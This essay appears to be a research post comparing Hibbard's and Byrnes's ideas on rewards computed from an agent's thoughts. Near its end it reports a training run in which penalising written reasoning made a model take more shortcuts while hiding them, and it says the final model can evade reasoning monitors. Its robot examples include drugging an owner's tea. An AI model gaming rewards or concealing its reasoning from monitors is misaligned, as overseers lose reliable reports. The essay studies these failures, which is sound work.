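Hibbard's agent has some protection against a related problem, rewriting its own utility function. He proves, under the usual assumptions, that an agent able to do this would choose not to, because it would judge the change by its current function. An agent with a learned value function has less protection, because its preferences shift towards whatever led to reward in the past. It doesn't need to plan the deception. A robot that forgot about the photograph by accident would get the same high reward as one that forgot on purpose,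 and either event would update its value function.

### Why closing your eyes to a spider doesn't help

Steven Byrnes thinks that human brains also compute some of their reward from thoughts. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he explains the advantage by comparing seeing a big spider with having reason to believe that one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are bad for you, but genes can build a crude detector only for the visible spider.

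If that detector were the only source of punishment, you could avoid punishment by closing your eyes. At first, the thought of the unseen spider would still be unpleasant because it resembles the sight of one. But the detector returns 0 while your eyes are closed, so your value function would gradually stop assigning negative value to a spider you can't see.

Byrnes's solution is a *short-term predictor*, a small learning circuit that takes in activity from the world model and learns to predict an innate reaction, such as the jolt of alarm that the spider detector triggers. Once trained, the predictor can trigger the reaction without the detector. When someone tells you there is a spider behind you, the predictor responds to your concept of a spider and you get a real punishment. Nothing then trains the value function to treat the unseen spider as harmless.

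But the predictor could unlearn what it learned in the same way. Each time you imagined a spider, the innate detector would not fire, which would correct the prediction towards zero. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by turning learning off. In his example, the predictor learns only while you are paying attention to what your eyes are seeing. When you remember or imagine something, it still produces an output, but its learning rate is zero.

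Attention also helps the predictor learn the right connection. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider scuttles across the corner of the room. If the predictor learned from whatever you were already thinking about, you might become afraid of Taylor Swift. According to Byrnes, the innate detector prevents this by forcing your eyes and thoughts onto the spider. The predictor then learns to connect the alarm with the shape and movement of spiders, and perhaps with that corner of the room.

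An engineer who copied this arrangement would use a crude detector to train a predictor, then rely heavily on the predictor. The predictor could respond to evidence that the detector can't use, such as a warning or an old cobweb. However, turning learning off also preserves the predictor's mistakes. If it has learned to react to something harmless, repeatedly imagining that thing calmly won't change the reaction, at least under the simple version of Byrnes's rule.

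### Reading someone else's feelings

Unlike a spider, another person's happiness has no recognisable shape. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a way for the brain to detect it. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a single signal, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a *conspecific* is another member of the same species). A short-term predictor also learns to switch on the flag, so the flag can come on when you think about a friend in another country.

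Byrnes thinks the flag briefly turns your attention away from your body's signals. The parts of your world model that normally represent your own feelings can then fit whatever else you are thinking about. If you have just looked up at Zoe, you are thinking about her, so these parts represent how she seems to feel.

In his example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss whose visits are stressful. One predictor of stress takes in what you see and has learned to respond to Zoe's arrival as bad news for you. Another takes in your feelings and learns only while you are attending to your own body, so it learns the seemingly trivial rule that you are stressed when you feel stressed. But when the flag is on, the feelings it takes in are Zoe's, or your impression of them, so its output shows how stressed she seems. The whole episode lasts a fraction of a second.

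This is one possible answer to Hibbard's matching problem. Your brainstem's innate circuits can't interpret most of what you imagine about other people, such as that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. But your brainstem has built-in signals for a racing heart, pain and pleasure, and it can train a predictor to recognise feelings, using your own as examples. The predictor then works on other people without anyone having labelled their feelings. To copy this in a household robot, engineers would first have to give the robot something comparable to human feelings, which might be hard.

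Byrnes goes on to suggest how the brain turns another person's feelings into reward. Leaving out the details, the reward is roughly

*r* = *f* × *k* × *p*

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems, with displeasure counting as negative, and *k* is how important the encounter feels. The factor *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If *k* is 2 and someone seems to be suffering at −3, a friend with *f* = 1 gives you −6, which would feel like sympathy. An enemy with *f* = −1 gives you +6, which would feel like gloating.

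### How much confidence this account deserves

All of this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes is more confident in some parts than others. He considers the parts about short-term predictors and innate detectors, including those for other people, "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the parts on controlled attention and reading feelings. He calls his proposed circuits for particular social instincts, such as the one that produces sympathy, "much more new and speculative", and says they are oversimplified at best.

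These are one researcher's estimates, and the more speculative parts have little direct evidence. Nobody has found the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by tracing where the innate face detectors send their output. He mentions experiments in which rats helped other rats or released them from restraints, but he admits that a simpler mechanism could explain them. Perhaps a happy rat squeaks in a certain way and other rats find the squeak rewarding. The reward would then come from a crude detector, which could be fooled by playing the squeak through a loudspeaker.

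A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several psychology experiments to test the theory, but Byrnes doubted that they would settle anything. If people who looked at an audience's eyes more had worse stage fright, he could say that eye contact causes it, and if they had less, he could say that frightened people avoid looking. Because the theory fits either result, the experiment would not support it. It is safer to treat Byrnes's account as a design that might work than as a description of the brain.

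### Rewards that depend on motives

Byrnes contrasts this kind of reward with "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. A behaviorist reward can't distinguish a robot that leaves the photograph alone for its owner's sake from one that does so because an engineer is watching. A reward that also depended on the robots' thoughts might go only to the first robot.

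In symbols, *r* = *d*(*x*) becomes *r* = *d*(*x*, *b*), where *b* is the activity of the agent's world model at that moment. Hibbard's utility also uses the world model, but depends on what the agent believes to be true. Byrnes's predictors respond to whatever the agent is thinking about, even things it knows are imaginary.

In Byrnes's account, the original cue also keeps working, because the innate detectors respond to faces and voices whatever the person believes about them. Hibbard says that when he watches a film, he updates his models of make-believe worlds, not his model of the real one. Yet people's hearts speed up at a virtual drop even when they know they are standing on a laboratory floor. An agent built like a person could therefore still fake the sight of its cue, or it could fake the thought instead.

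### Imagined admirers and averted eyes

People do seem to fake the thought. "Approval Reward", a drive Byrnes describes, makes people want their friends and idols to think well of them. It can respond to good evidence long after the event. If an important person said something confusing to you an hour ago and you only now realise it was a compliment, you get the reward now, whereas a camera with a smile detector could never produce this delayed reward.

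People can also feel proud of a compliment they only imagine. Someone alone can picture a teacher they admire being impressed by them and feel proud, even though the teacher is asleep at the time. The target state, being admired, is absent, and the cue is the person's own thought.

This has useful effects. Byrnes thinks that people help others partly because they enjoy picturing themselves as someone whom others would admire for it, and this motive works even when nobody is watching. A reader also asked why people feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied that people can be sure they won't be found out and still feel a little of the fear of it. So the circuit responds to the imagined discovery even when the person believes, on reflection, that it won't happen.

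Sympathy gives people a reason to control their thoughts in the other direction. What Byrnes calls "Sympathy Reward" is unpleasant when a friend is suffering. Helping the friend stops the unpleasantness, but so does anything that stops the circuit from responding. He lists five ways this can happen:

1. You don't think about the other person at all.
2. You think about them without seeing them as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face, or by regarding them as a machine.
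3. You see them as an enemy.
4. You see them as unimportant.
5. You believe that they are doing fine when they aren't.

Each of these can happen innocently, but Byrnes argues that people also drift towards them because they bring relief. The easiest is to look away. If they can't do that, people can come to see the sufferer as less than human, or make up reasons why the sufferer is content. In the formula for sympathy, these tricks stop the circuit from reading *p*, change the sign of *f*, shrink *k* or raise the apparent *p*, without making the other person any happier.

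Hibbard's formula is less open to the first of these tricks. It sums over everything in the agent's model, so a miserable owner lowers the robot's utility even when the robot isn't thinking about them. A brain apparently reacts to one thought at a time. If thinking about a suffering owner gives −6 and thinking about the weather gives 0, a robot with a brain-like reward has a reason to think about the weather. Engineers could make the reward program check on the owner at regular intervals, but the robot might still persuade itself that the owner was fine.

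Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever look at suffering. He thinks other forces counteract the urge to look away, including the pleasure of seeming compassionate, love, and the kind of anxiety that keeps bringing your mind back to a problem. This is plausible, though people would presumably look away from unpleasant sights even if his account of the brain were wrong.

Sympathy can motivate the wrong action even without self-deception. Byrnes says it gives people some motive to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, much like the robot that puts a euphoric drug in its owner's tea. He thinks the wish for approval usually outweighs this motive in people, because they can imagine what the friend would think of them. A robot with sympathy but no wish for approval might give the drug anyway.

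### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which already gives developers something like a record of thoughts that they can read. The record isn't always complete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains. Developers could still reward or punish a model for what it writes there, and Google once did so by accident.

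*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good score without doing the task properly. During training, open talk of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

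Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The 61 percent refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common.

Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would have been 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled and open ones would have fallen by only a tenth, but an engineer who judged by the drop in vocabulary would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

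To see how this could happen, suppose that passing the grader earns a reward of 1 and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A shortcut always passes, while an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.3, a shortcut the agent mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1, so training will favour the unmentioned shortcut. Training would favour honesty only if the penalty also caught unmentioned shortcuts or honest work earned more.

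Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty reduced such mentions, since otherwise they should have declined in both runs. But as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, training may simply have reinforced attempts that happened to score well, in this case ones that didn't mention the shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything.

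The result counts strongly against computing reward from what a model writes about its thoughts, because training can change that writing as easily as any other behaviour. In Google's run, the same training changed both what the model did and what it wrote. The result counts less strongly against Hibbard's or Byrnes's proposals, which would read the world model directly. In Byrnes's picture, reward trains the value function and not the world model, so a reward for believing that the owner is happy wouldn't directly change the robot's concept of happiness.

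Keeping the two kinds of learning apart offers only partial protection, because a value function can still favour thoughts that bring reward. For the person who looks away from a suffering friend, reward may have changed what they choose to think about without distorting their concept of suffering.

Google currently avoids using its monitors of written reasoning as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays useful for catching misbehaviour. Even so, the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads the report as showing that the finished model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive, though it then does worse on hard tasks. A designer who wants to compute reward from an agent's thoughts can't leave them out of the reward to help keep them readable.
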